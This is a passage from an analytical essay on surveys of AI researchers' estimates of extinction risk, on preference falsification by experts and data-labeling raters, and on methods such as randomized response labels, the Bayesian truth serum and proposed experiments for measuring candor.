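| Run by | Research group focused on advanced AI | University department that studies science and society | Fellow of an AI safety program |
| People invited | About 20,000 authors at six AI venues | 99,516 authors of AI preprints | 1,090, mostly authors at one conference |
| Replies | 15% | 8% began, 4% analyzed | 10% |
| Question | Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | Greatest single worry | Agreement with nine statements |
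| Result | Median of 5% or 10% | 3.4% named existential risk | 77% said researchers should be concerned |

The response rates depend on which replies one counts. AI Impacts compares its own 15% with 4% for the London survey, while O'Donovan's team reports 7.6% for the same survey. The 15% includes everyone who answered anything, and the 4% includes only replies that passed the London team's checks. If both surveys count only people who finished, the rates are about 14% for AI Impacts and 5% for the London survey.

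None of the three surveys published names alongside answers, so colleagues could not look up what a respondent had said. But the organizers wrote to people individually, and AI Impacts had to know where to send each respondent $50. A nervous respondent would therefore have worried more about the organizers than about anyone else.

### Why 3% and 5% don't conflict

Suppose 100 researchers all think AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction. Three worry most about extinction, and the other 97 worry more about fraud and propaganda, which they think are certain to get worse. In a survey about their greatest worry, 3% would name extinction, and in a survey about the probability of extinction, the median answer would be 5%. Both results would be correct, and all the researchers would have answered honestly.

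Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, calls the London result "a clear corrective to the media hype". It does correct the impression that most AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction, but not the 5% figure, because the study didn't measure how likely participants thought extinction was.

One could object that a person who really believed in a 5% chance of extinction would worry about little else. With about 8 billion people alive, that chance amounts to 400 million expected deaths, far more than anyone expects from fraud. Together, then, the two results suggest that most researchers either don't rank their worries by expected deaths or don't hold the 5% as firmly as they would hold a measurement. Many people worry most about harms they can already see or could help prevent.

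Experts who are optimistic about AI can also think the risk is substantial. In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought that very advanced AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, but 48% of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. In the London survey, 87% said that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and many of them could also think there is a substantial chance of a very bad outcome.

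The 3.4% also depends on how the team drew its categories. Another 4.0% of answers concerned "alignment and control", 2.0% "advanced AI", 1.6% unspecified "safety" and 1.0% "disempowerment". One answer in the last category mentioned the "eventual disempowerment of humans", which would have been counted together with extinction under the 2023 survey's question. With the 3.4%, these categories add up to 12%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one. Combined worry about advanced AI would then be about as common as worry about malicious use, but much less common than worry about bad or careless use of any kind, which nearly 25% mentioned.

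### How the question changes the answer

The 2023 survey provides the clearest evidence on how wording affects answers, because the organizers assigned its three extinction questions at random. One was about "future AI advances" causing extinction or similar disempowerment, another was about the same outcome within the next 100 years, and the third was about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it.

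Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could end in disaster, so the third question should get the lowest answers, or at most equal ones. Yet its median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for each of the other two. Naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine. The groups that received each version were similar and had the same reasons to fear embarrassment, so differences in belief or candor can't easily explain the gap.

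Because people favor round numbers, a few changed answers can double the median. If 49 of 100 respondents answer 10% or more and the next 20 all answer 5%, the median is 5%. If two of those 20 switch to 10%, the median becomes 10%. The share of respondents at or above a fixed threshold changes more gradually. Across the survey's questions about outcomes as bad as extinction, the share answering at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51%. This 13-point range is larger than the biases that list experiments usually find in other populations.

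Wording was also one reason Thomas Dietterich declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of the questions came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some asked respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task. Such an assumption can greatly change a respondent's answer. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that these machines will exist, and a 10% chance that they will cause a catastrophe if they do. She should answer 10% to a question that assumes they exist and 5% to one that doesn't. A news report that gave the 10% figure without the assumption would make her estimate look twice as high as it is.

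This criticism doesn't apply to the main extinction questions, which don't tell respondents to assume anything about such machines. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam answered the survey and later regretted it, because those questions asked about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. O'Donovan's team objects more broadly that asking experts for probabilities treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future, and conceals how uncertain and varied their views are.

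AI Impacts replies that it asks about several topics in more than one way for this reason, and reports how much the answers differ. Half of the respondents saw questions about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before anything mentioned extinction. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, told Scientific American that such questions shouldn't replace all others, but that at least one survey should ask them. This is a fair reason to ask the questions, but it doesn't make any single estimate exact.

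People who type 5% may not mean anything like 5%. AI Impacts cites a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which one group first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. But AI Impacts points out that someone who means 0.0001% would more naturally type 0 or 1 than 5, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher numbers than other researchers. Still, if the effect were common among AI researchers, it would be much larger than any plausible effect of social pressure.

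Field's results suggest a milder version of the same problem. If 77% agree that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agree that these risks are overstated, then at least 20% must agree with both statements. Someone can consistently take a danger seriously and think others exaggerate it, but some of the overlap may also come from people's tendency to agree with whatever statement a survey gives them. A newspaper could accurately report either figure alone, and readers would get opposite impressions depending on which one it chose.

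### Who replies

About 14% of the people invited to the 2023 survey reached its end, and half of the respondents gave extinction or something similar at least a 5% chance. They make up 7% of everyone invited. The other 86% did not tell the organizers what they thought. If none of them would have given 5% or more, the share among all those invited is 7%, and if every one of them would have, it is 93%. In general, if a fraction r replies and a fraction p of the replies give a certain answer, the share among all those invited lies between

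r × p and r × p + (1 − r)

The gap between these limits is 1 − r, which is 86 points here. Inviting more people doesn't narrow it unless a larger fraction replies. Fewer than 4% of those invited answered the London question about worries, and the limits for that question are 0.1% and 96%.

Falsification hardly changes such a range. If respondents had misreported their views enough to shift the survey's 50% by 10 points in either direction, the range would widen only from 7–93% to 5.6–94.4%.

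Nobody believes the extremes, since they require every silent researcher to be on the same side. But a moderate difference in willingness to reply is enough to matter. Suppose 17.5% of the researchers who put the risk at 5% or more reply, compared with 11.7% of the others. If 40% of those invited are in the first group, they will still write half of the replies:

0.4 × 17.5% = 7% and 0.6 × 11.7% = 7%

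The survey would then be wrong by 10 points even though everyone who answered was honest. For this to happen, the first group needs to be only one and a half times as likely to reply as the second. A gender gap of about this size occurred in 2023, when women took part at around two-thirds of the overall rate. Women also tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad.

AI Impacts has good evidence that enthusiasts didn't produce the 5% median. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought "little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. These respondents are unlikely to have joined the survey to promote a subject they had barely thought about.

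This doesn't cover people who stay away because they dislike the subject, as Dietterich did, but they are probably few. Only about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering, and many of them probably left before the page that first mentioned extinction. Even if everyone who left would have given less than 5%, counting them would lower the share giving at least 5% from 50% to about 42%. In the 2024 round, AI Impacts asked people who declined the survey for their reasons. Twelve replied, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent harm that they expected from such research.

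Most of the people who didn't reply never saw the questions, so their views on extinction can't have influenced their decision much, but their seniority might have. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face ignored her invitation because she gets too many requests from strangers, and she suspects that junior people are more likely to answer. She also criticized the invitation list, which left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. That could raise or lower estimates of extinction risk, because people who expect AI to become very powerful may expect both more good and more harm from it.

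Field's survey shows how much the mix of respondents can matter. Respondents rated the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Academics averaged 3.27, people in industry 3.57 and AI safety researchers 1.57. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, and most came from the fellowship program where Field worked. If half the sample had been safety researchers and the other half academics, the average would have been 2.4, and the headline result would have been that experts disagree with the statement.

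Self-selected audiences can differ even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that organizers at Harvard asked people attending an event on the subject a version of the main extinction question. Before the event, the median answer was about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. The attendees weren't a sample of experts, and the wording differed slightly, but much of the gap probably comes from who chooses to attend such an event.

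### What people believe

Survey results sometimes change because people have learned something. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that AI Impacts' respondents in 2022 saw a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2060, while those in 2023 saw the same chance by 2047. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. The organizers also extended their invitations from two publication venues to six, so some of the 13-year shift may reflect a different group of respondents rather than changed minds.

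The median chance of extinction was 5% in both years. It may not have changed because machines that arrive sooner aren't necessarily more dangerous, or because a median at a popular round number can stay the same while many individual answers change. Both explanations are simpler than falsification, which might keep the median at 5% if that is the highest number a respectable researcher can give.

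In the London survey, researchers' worries also varied with their beliefs about the technology. About 5% of those who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Only 2% of those who thought it was inevitable named hype, compared with 10% of the others. This pattern is consistent with people mostly writing what they thought, but researchers who share a belief may also share colleagues, and so may have answered with the same audience in mind.

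### Sponsors and names

The best-known dispute about whether experts adjust their answers to a survey according to who sponsors it concerns a small 2021 survey by Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI. He sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. The median answers were a 20% chance that too little technical safety research would drastically reduce the value of the future, and a 30% chance that AI systems would drastically reduce it by failing to do what the people deploying them intended. Respondents could name their organization or leave the field blank, and Bensinger published the answers without respondents' names.

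One commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* guessed that three small effects together explained why its estimates differed from others, including those of people at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes. The effects were chance, "publicity/attribution selecting for lower estimates", and respondents "being influenced by knowing this survey was from Rob".

If people with high estimates are reluctant to state them under their own names, the estimates in circulation will be too low even though each is sincere. A survey that doesn't require names should reduce this self-censorship. If respondents raised their numbers because a MIRI employee was asking, they were falsifying their beliefs, and Bensinger's survey overstated the risk. Seeing Bensinger's name might also have reminded a respondent of MIRI's arguments and led them to sincerely settle on a higher number.

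The survey can't separate these possibilities, because all respondents knew who was asking and had the same choice about naming an employer. The comparison with 2008 doesn't help much either, because the conference participants estimated only the chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while Bensinger's questions covered any drastic loss of future value, at any time.

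Similar doubts arose about a more recent survey, conducted in February 2026 before an invitation-only Summit on Existential Security. Attendees estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and the median among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly was 25%. Critics commenting on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* complained of an echo chamber, because the organizers had chosen whom to invite and had circulated memos on the survey's topics. An organizer conceded that the memos probably influenced some people, but thought that many had answered before reading them. The published answers could also look more uniform than the group was, if attendees with unusual estimates were less willing to share them.

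Sponsors can influence a survey by choosing its subject and respondents. The Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, supported a survey of 111 national security practitioners. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* presents the results as revealing "urgent concerns". The respondents may well have been sincere, but a sponsor with other priorities might have asked them about Chinese competition instead.

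Critics have raised the same issue about AI Impacts. Some of its funding came from organizations that promote effective altruism, a movement to do the most good with limited resources, and many effective altruists consider AI an existential threat. In 2022 AI Impacts tried invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of MIRI and Oxford, and one with no logos. All of them got response rates of 8% to 9%, which is some evidence that sponsors don't determine who replies. It was not a careful experiment, because Grace also changed other parts of the invitation, and it measured how many people answered rather than what they said. The 2016 survey had found the same 5% median for an extremely bad outcome when, in Grace's view, MIRI was much less famous and AI Impacts was hardly known.

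### What a test of candor would need

According to Karanam, about the same share of experts in universities and in industry named existential risk. This may suggest that employers aren't pressing their staff to play the danger down, since such pressure might make company researchers mention it less. But the shares could also be equal if company researchers were more worried in private and hid part of their worry.

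The answers about the environment are more suggestive of preference falsification. About 2% of university researchers named AI's environmental harm as their main worry, while the figure for company researchers rounded to zero. Data centers' use of power and water is an embarrassing subject for AI companies, so some employees may have avoided mentioning it even in a confidential survey. But it is equally plausible that the people who worry about it most don't take jobs at these companies.

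Professional norms could also affect the numbers experts give. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an essay by an academic AI researcher, says that the field's early promises damaged its reputation during the "AI winters", and that researchers responded by valuing rigorous results over predictions. An academic trained in this tradition might enter 1% because a higher number feels unscientific, or might not answer at all. She might also have absorbed the norm so completely that she believes the 1% figure.

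To find out whether experts misstate the risk in public, the organizers of a survey would have to vary only whether answers were public or anonymous. They could invite everyone in the same way and, once people had started, divide them at random into two halves. They would tell one half that they planned to publish each person's estimate of extinction risk under that person's name, and the other half that nobody, including the organizers, could connect an estimate to a person. Both halves would then answer the same question. A lower share of estimates above 5% in the named group would suggest that experts understate the risk in public, and a higher share would suggest that they overstate it. The organizers would also have to count the people who quit on hearing about publication, since those dropouts could produce the same difference.

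People must be divided into groups after they have agreed to take part. If the invitation mentioned names, different people would accept each version, and the results would again mix up who answers with what they are willing to say.

Such a test needs a large but feasible survey. With 2,778 respondents split into two equal groups, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 points. With Field's 111 respondents, the difference would have to be about 27 points for the same chance of detection.

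## Ways of asking that reduce falsification

Comparing a named group with an anonymous one would show how much experts adjust their answers when they can be identified. People who run surveys or labeling projects also need ways to get franker answers. Blair and colleagues' four conditions suggest four: remove the audience, keep it from learning the answer, hide which answer it wants, or reduce the consequences of giving an unwelcome one.

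### What 121 experiments found

*Unraveling honest responding* (Zaal, Ongena and colleagues, 2026) reviews 121 experiments on reducing socially desirable responding, all conducted in Western countries and published between 2017 and 2021. The most common topics were health, stereotypes and politics, and the list of topics includes neither data labeling nor AI risk. The table gives the number of experiments in which each method significantly reduced the bias on most of the questions.

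| Method | Experiments | Successes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face-saving wording | 18 | 18 | 100% |
| Asking people to be honest | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Changing the sponsor | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| List experiment | 29 | 15 | 52% |
| Changing the mode, such as an online form instead of an interview | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| Asking what other people do or think | 13 | 6 | 46% |
| Randomized response and crosswise questions | 19 | 8 | 42% |
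| More anonymity | 4 | 0 | 0% |

These shares are a poor way to rank the methods. Face-saving wording reassures people that others also break the norm, offers them an excuse, or both. Its 18 successes come from only four papers, and 15 of the 18 used nearly identical wording to ask about breaking COVID-19 restrictions. In one example, people asked whether they had gone shopping could answer "yes", "no" or "only when necessary". Someone who bought only food, as the rules allowed, could truthfully choose the last answer and appear to admit a violation.

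The 52% for list experiments is the share that reached statistical significance, which depends partly on sample size, so it doesn't show how often lists work. If the true bias is 8 points, a list experiment with 1,000 people has only about a 29% chance of detecting it, so even a perfect list would usually count as a failure. Careless answers can also inflate an estimate and make a bad list look successful.

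The figure for randomized techniques includes eight experiments from one paper whose researchers created conditions in which they expected the technique to fail. Without those, the success rate is 8 out of 11, or 73%. Zaal and colleagues also left out unpublished work, which may contain more failures.

### Taking away the audience

Most experiments on mode compared an interview with a form that people fill in alone, and those that found a difference mostly favored the form. But they had the review's worst scores for assigning people to groups at random.

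Raters and experts already give most of their answers on a screen, so moving questions to a screen would help them little. More privacy could still help where someone else is in the room. Workshop organizers could collect each expert's estimate privately before the discussion starts, and a labeling company could keep managers away from annotators' screens during sensitive comparisons.

### Making the answer untraceable

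Anonymity, the most obvious remedy, failed in all four experiments. In one of them, participants worked behind closed doors, never met the experimenter, and collected their pay with a random code. Zaal and colleagues say that online survey participants often assume they are anonymous anyway, so a stronger promise of anonymity may add little. They also consider four experiments too few to support a conclusion.

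A promise of anonymity would change more for raters than for experts, because a vendor normally stores every label with the rater's account number. The vendor could remove that number from answers to sensitive comparisons before anyone reads them, but it could then no longer use those answers to dismiss careless raters or follow one person's choices over time. Survey organizers can protect experts by handling payments through a separate form, but they then cannot ask a respondent about a surprising answer.

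### Labels with a known error rate

Randomized response can protect a rater even if her account number stays attached to the label. Suppose she prefers the blunter answer about immigration. Her device reverses her choice with a set probability, say 25%, and sends the company only the result. A reviewer who believes that 30% of raters prefer the blunter answer, and who sees a label favoring it, should then be only 56% confident that she prefers it.

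The developer can correct for these reversals because it knows how often they happen. Training works by reducing a loss, a number that is high when the model disagrees with a label. Let y be the label the developer receives, 1 − y the opposite label, and L the ordinary loss. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace L(y) with

[(1 − q)L(y) − qL(1 − y)] / (1 − 2q)

With q at 0.25, this is 1.5 times the loss for the received label minus 0.5 times the loss for the opposite one. Three times out of four the received label is the rater's real choice, and one time out of four it is the reverse. The average is therefore

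0.75 × [1.5 L(real) − 0.5 L(reverse)] + 0.25 × [1.5 L(reverse) − 0.5 L(real)] = L(real)

The terms for the reversed label cancel, and on average the developer trains on the rater's real choice.

Randomized response makes the results less precise. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that their bound on the error grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2q), where q is the probability that a label is flipped. At q = 0.25 the bound doubles, and because error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, the developer needs about four times as many labels to compensate. At q = 0.4 the developer needs 25 times as many, and at q = 0.5 the labels are pure noise. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025) shows that randomized response matches the best worst-case guarantee available to any method that disguises each label before the developer sees it. Later training can't weaken the protection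 unless someone has kept the original labels.

A recent experiment suggests that the loss of accuracy can be small. In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026), Jiang, Xiao and colleagues trained models on Anthropic's public comparisons at a privacy level equivalent to reversing 27% of labels. A model with 3 billion parameters agreed with the human choice in 63.6% of test pairs, compared with 64.8% after ordinary training and 60.3% after training on reversed labels without correction.

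In this experiment the developer held the real labels and added the randomness during training. But the formulas of Jiang and colleagues change the model by the same amounts, with the same probabilities, as randomly reversing labels and then using the corrected loss. The model's accuracy should therefore fall about as little if the raters' own devices reverse the labels.

Where the reversing happens matters a great deal to the rater. If the developer adds the randomness, outsiders who examine the finished model can't be confident about the rater's choice, but her reviewer can still read it. Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, add the randomness even later, after pooling many people's answers to the World Values Survey. Randomized response gave better predictions than two other privacy methods at most settings, but it didn't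 hide a respondent's answer from the pollster. In the version analyzed in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025), the developer receives only the randomized label, which is the protection a nervous rater needs.

### Why raters have to believe it

Suppose 60% of raters privately prefer answer A, but a quarter of those who prefer it don't trust the device and mark B. Then only 45% of all raters mark A, and the device's noise changes that share to 47.5%. The correction removes the noise and returns 45%, which is still 15 points below the share who privately prefer A.

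Raters may also resist a procedure they fully understand. In experiments designed to make randomized response fail, people ignored the instructions when following them could make an innocent person look guilty. A rater who sincerely prefers the neutral answer may likewise object when her device reports the blunter one. The vendor would have to stop judging her by individual labels, since a quarter of them would be wrong by design. She might trust a die more than the vendor's software, but rolling one for every comparison is slow, and nobody would know if she ignored it.

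The protection also weakens as a rater labels more pairs. If a rater who always prefers the blunter answer judges 100 pairs about immigration, about 75 of her labels will favor it, compared with about 25 for a colleague who always prefers the neutral one. A reviewer could easily tell the two raters apart. Simple randomized response would have to reverse 49.7% of her 100 answers to protect them together as well as q = 0.25 protects a single answer, and the developer would need more than 30,000 times as many labels as without randomization. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) calls the method unsuitable when each person contributes many labels. A vendor could give each rater only a few sensitive pairs and recruit more raters.

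When ordinary users supply the feedback, hiding the label may not be enough to protect their privacy. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) also treats the prompt and the answers as private, because a user's question about a medical condition can reveal more than her choice between two replies.

Repetition isn't a problem for experts, who would answer only one or two such questions. With 1,321 respondents and q at 0.25, the standard error for a yes-or-no question would be about 2.8 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a direct question. A list experiment of the same size would be far less precise than either. But the organizers would learn only what share of experts put the risk above some threshold, not each person's estimate.

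### Hiding which answer is wanted

People can't give the approved answer if they don't know what it is, but a survey's sponsor can suggest it. One team in the review asked about teaching children with special needs in ordinary classrooms. Some participants thought the survey came from a university's institute of inclusive education, and others thought it came from an invented group called "No Experiments with Our Children". The supposed sponsor affected their answers, but Zaal and colleagues warn that the same sponsor can reduce bias in one group and increase it in another.

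No sponsor of a survey on AI risk would seem neutral to everyone. A safety nonprofit seems to want high estimates of risk, and an AI company may seem to want low ones. If a safety group ran the survey jointly with a university department known for its skepticism about AI risk, respondents would find it harder to guess which answers the sponsors wanted, and the organizers would not have to lie about who was paying.

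Organizers can also say less about their purpose, as AI Impacts did when it invited people to a survey on "the future of AI progress". A vendor shouldn't hide from raters that their labels train a model, even though Treiman and colleagues found that knowing this changes people's choices. But it can mix a few comparisons about immigration into many about cooking and travel, so that raters don't suspect that it is testing their politics.

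Another remedy is to ask raters two questions about each pair: "Which answer do the guidelines require?" and "Which answer do you prefer?" A rater can then show that she knows the guidelines in her first answer and doesn't have to in her second. The vendor would review only the first answer, and the developer would know which question each label answers. The review includes no experiment on this design, and it doubles the number of questions. It would fail if raters suspected that the second answer counted against them.

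### Making an unwelcome answer cheaper

Face-saving wording is easy to adapt to both raters and experts. A vendor could tell raters that experienced colleagues often disagree about a pair. A survey could say that some researchers consider extinction from AI practically impossible, while others consider it likely. The survey's sentence has to mention both sides, because experts face pressure in both directions, and reassuring only the worried ones would suggest which answer the organizers want. It should also avoid numbers, which respondents might copy.

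Pay is simpler to fix. A vendor that pays raters for agreeing with one another can pay a flat rate instead, and check for carelessness with questions that have a correct answer, such as whether a reply followed an instruction to use only three sentences. A rater could pass these checks and still choose at random between two answers on immigration. Developers have to weigh that risk against the earlier finding that random errors usually damage a reward model less than errors that all lean the same way.

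### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Flat pay removes a reason to lie. The Bayesian truth serum, which the MIT economist Drazen Prelec published in 2004, goes further and gives people a reason to be honest. Each respondent answers a question and predicts how everyone else will answer. The score for an answer is

ln(share who gave the answer / average predicted share)

The average prediction is a geometric mean, and respondents also earn points for accurate predictions. Suppose researchers are asked whether the chance of extinction is at least 10%. If 30% say yes and the average prediction for "yes" was 20%, everyone who said yes earns ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.41. If the average prediction for "no" was 80%, everyone who said no earns ln(0.7/0.8) = −0.13.

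The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Suppose worried researchers think 40% of the field is worried, and unworried researchers think only 10% is. If each group knows what the other thinks, a worried researcher expects 40% to say yes and the average prediction to be about 17%. She expects to earn 0.83 by saying yes and to lose 0.24 by saying no. An unworried researcher expects 10% to say yes and the average prediction to be slightly higher, so he does better by saying no. Unlike paying people for agreement, the serum gives people in a minority no reason to hide their opinion.

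*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) tested this scoring method by asking 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognized. A third of the items did not exist. Some participants could earn 10 cents for every item they claimed to know. Those who also competed for a $25 bonus based on their truth-serum scores claimed to know fewer of the invented items than the control group, and about as many of the real ones.

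The participants had heard that an MIT professor invented Bayesian truth serum and that it rewards honesty, so its reputation may explain part of the effect. But in a later experiment, people who received payments without any explanation also claimed to recognize fewer made-up items as the survey went on. The method outperformed a signed oath of honesty, too.

Weaver and Prelec acknowledge that honesty is not the only stable outcome. If every rater marks the neutral answer and predicts that everyone else will, they all score zero, just as they would if they sincerely agreed. The organizers also need to know who gave which answer to pay the bonus, which makes a promise of anonymity harder to believe.

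Peer prediction, a related method that Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser described in 2005, doesn't ask respondents for predictions. The organizer uses each rater's answer to forecast another rater's, and pays the first rater according to the forecast's accuracy. Suppose the other rater has a 70% chance of choosing answer A if the first prefers A, and a 50% chance if the first prefers B. A rater who prefers B should say so, because that produces the correct forecast of 50%, while answering "A" would produce a forecast that is too high. But the organizer must know these percentages in advance, and probably won't for a new question about immigration.

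### Raters who want to steer the model

All these payments assume that raters don't care how the model turns out. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who misreport their preferences to pull the model toward their own views. Such misreporting is closer to strategic voting than to preference falsification, and anonymity would not stop it.

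Kleine Buening and colleagues propose estimating each rater's preferences separately and then taking the median. Suppose three raters value neutrality at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the third reports 5 instead. The average jumps from 0.53 to 1.9, but the median stays at 0.5, so she gains nothing by exaggerating. They also prove that with k raters, a method that never rewards misreporting can do k times worse than the best possible model in the worst case. The median avoids this only under further assumptions, and it then only approximately removes the incentive to misreport.

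Taking the median does little to correct for falsification when most raters share the same fear. If the second and third raters both report 0.2 to please a reviewer, the median falls to 0.2.

### Forecasts that nobody can score

Forecasting tournaments reward people for assigning high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. This gives forecasters a reason to state what they believe, even when colleagues would disapprove. The incentive can't work for human extinction, because rewards could be paid only if people survived, and in that case the best-scoring forecast is always 0%. A tournament can score nearer questions, such as whether an AI system will cause a certain kind of accident by next December. But an expert who answers those frankly may still misreport the probability she assigns to extinction.

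In 2021, Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting the median forecast of another skilled group. If the two groups can't communicate, the truth may be the easiest target for both. On questions whose outcomes later became known, this method produced forecasts about as accurate as those from ordinary scoring.

In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants to give their own probabilities and to predict other people's. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in earlier tournaments) put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. The participants most worried about AI overestimated how high other people's forecasts would be.

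Reciprocal scoring, which grades forecasters on how well they predict another group's answers, rewards effort but may not reward candor. If all the experts in that group privately think the risk is 20% but say 5%, the forecaster who predicts 5% scores best. Forecasters can aim for a respectable round number as easily as for the truth. The method would be more useful if the other group answered anonymously.

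The rewards for honesty are also small compared with what an expert may fear losing. Suppose honesty raises a researcher's chance of winning a $25 bonus from one in three to one in two, which is worth about $4. If she believes that an unwelcome answer has even a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing her a job worth $200,000, her expected loss is $200. In Weaver and Prelec's experiment, someone who falsely claimed to know all 24 invented items could earn only $2.40, so the serum had to overcome only a small incentive to lie. Rewards of this size may persuade people to think harder, but protection matters more than a bonus to an expert who fears for her reputation.

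### Do AI judges avoid the problem?

Replacing human raters with AI models would not necessarily prevent falsification, because models also tend to give socially desirable answers, even though they have no jobs to lose. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) tested models from 2023 and early 2024 with personality questionnaires. GPT-4's answers shifted toward socially desirable answers by 1.2 human standard deviations when it saw 20 questions at a time instead of one, which allowed it to recognize a personality test. Wording the questions in reverse roughly halved the effect.

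*Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) provides closer evidence on labeling. Three small open models of about 7 billion parameters each labeled tweets whose correct labels people had already agreed on. Of the tweets about abortion, 67.5% opposed it. One model put that share at 27.9% and the other two at 43.9%, mainly because they labeled too many tweets as neutral. On hate speech, two models labeled more than half of the harmless tweets as hateful. The third estimated the share of hateful tweets at exactly the correct 43%, but only because its errors canceled out. It missed 32% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 24% of the others.

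None of the four prompts Kotte tried fixed these errors in all three models. A reminder about safety and fairness lowered one model's estimate of opposition to abortion from 43.9% to 37.1%, while letting it reason first raised the estimate to 53.9%.

Neither study measures the bias of current AI judges, which are far more capable than the ones they tested. A developer can measure it by comparing a judge's labels with human labels, but if the human labelers falsified their preferences, the most accurate judge will look biased. An AI judge can reduce the number of human labels a developer needs, but the remaining labels have to be sincere.

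### A test for raters

A developer could measure falsification among its own raters by having 450 of them each compare 40 pairs of answers. Twenty pairs would be sensitive, such as answers about immigration, religion or dark jokes. A separate panel would first mark which answer in each of these pairs a reviewer would probably favor. The other 20 pairs would each have a correct answer.

After raters accept the job, the developer divides them at random into two groups of 225. Both groups receive the same flat pay and the same question, "Which answer do you prefer?" The developer truthfully tells the first group that a reviewer will read their choices next to their account numbers and decide whom to invite for more work. The second group's choices go to a university without account numbers, and the university gives the developer only totals. Putting each rater in only one group avoids the habits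 that Treiman and colleagues observed when participants moved from one condition to the other.

The main result is the difference in how often the two groups choose the answer that a reviewer would favor. If the rates are 60% and 55%, each group needs about 1,530 independent labels for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But labels from the same rater tend to be similar. If their correlation is 0.1 and each rater gives 20 labels, each group needs 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many, or about 4,440 labels, which 222 raters can supply.

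The pairs with correct answers would reveal whether the audience only made raters more careful. A week later, the university could show the private group a few of the sensitive pairs again to check that they had stable preferences to hide. At the end, everyone would say who they thought could see their choices, because the test would fail if the second group didn't believe the promise. At two minutes per comparison and $15 an hour, the first round would cost about $9,000 in wages.

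### A test for experts

For experts, the most useful addition to the named and anonymous groups is a third group that gets the ordinary confidentiality of existing surveys. About 2,850 researchers would take part, roughly as many as in 2023. At a response rate of 15%, this means inviting 19,000 people. Once they have started, the organizers divide them at random into three groups of 950:

- The first group learns that the organizers will publish each estimate with the respondent's name.
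- The second gets the usual promise of confidentiality, and the organizers can link answers to people.
- The third answers on a separate site run by an outside institution, which doesn't record who is answering. Respondents claim their payment with a code that isn't connected to their answers.

All three groups answer the same question about the probability of extinction, and respondents can say they have no estimate. The organizers compare the share of each group that answers 10% or more, rather than the medians. They also report how many people in each group quit or declined to give a number. With groups of this size, the survey would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6.5 percentage points between any two groups.

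A gap between the second and third groups would mean that confidential surveys like the one in 2023 don't accurately measure what researchers think. If those two groups agree and only the first differs, the published medians probably reflect what researchers think, and experts distort their views when they speak under their own names.
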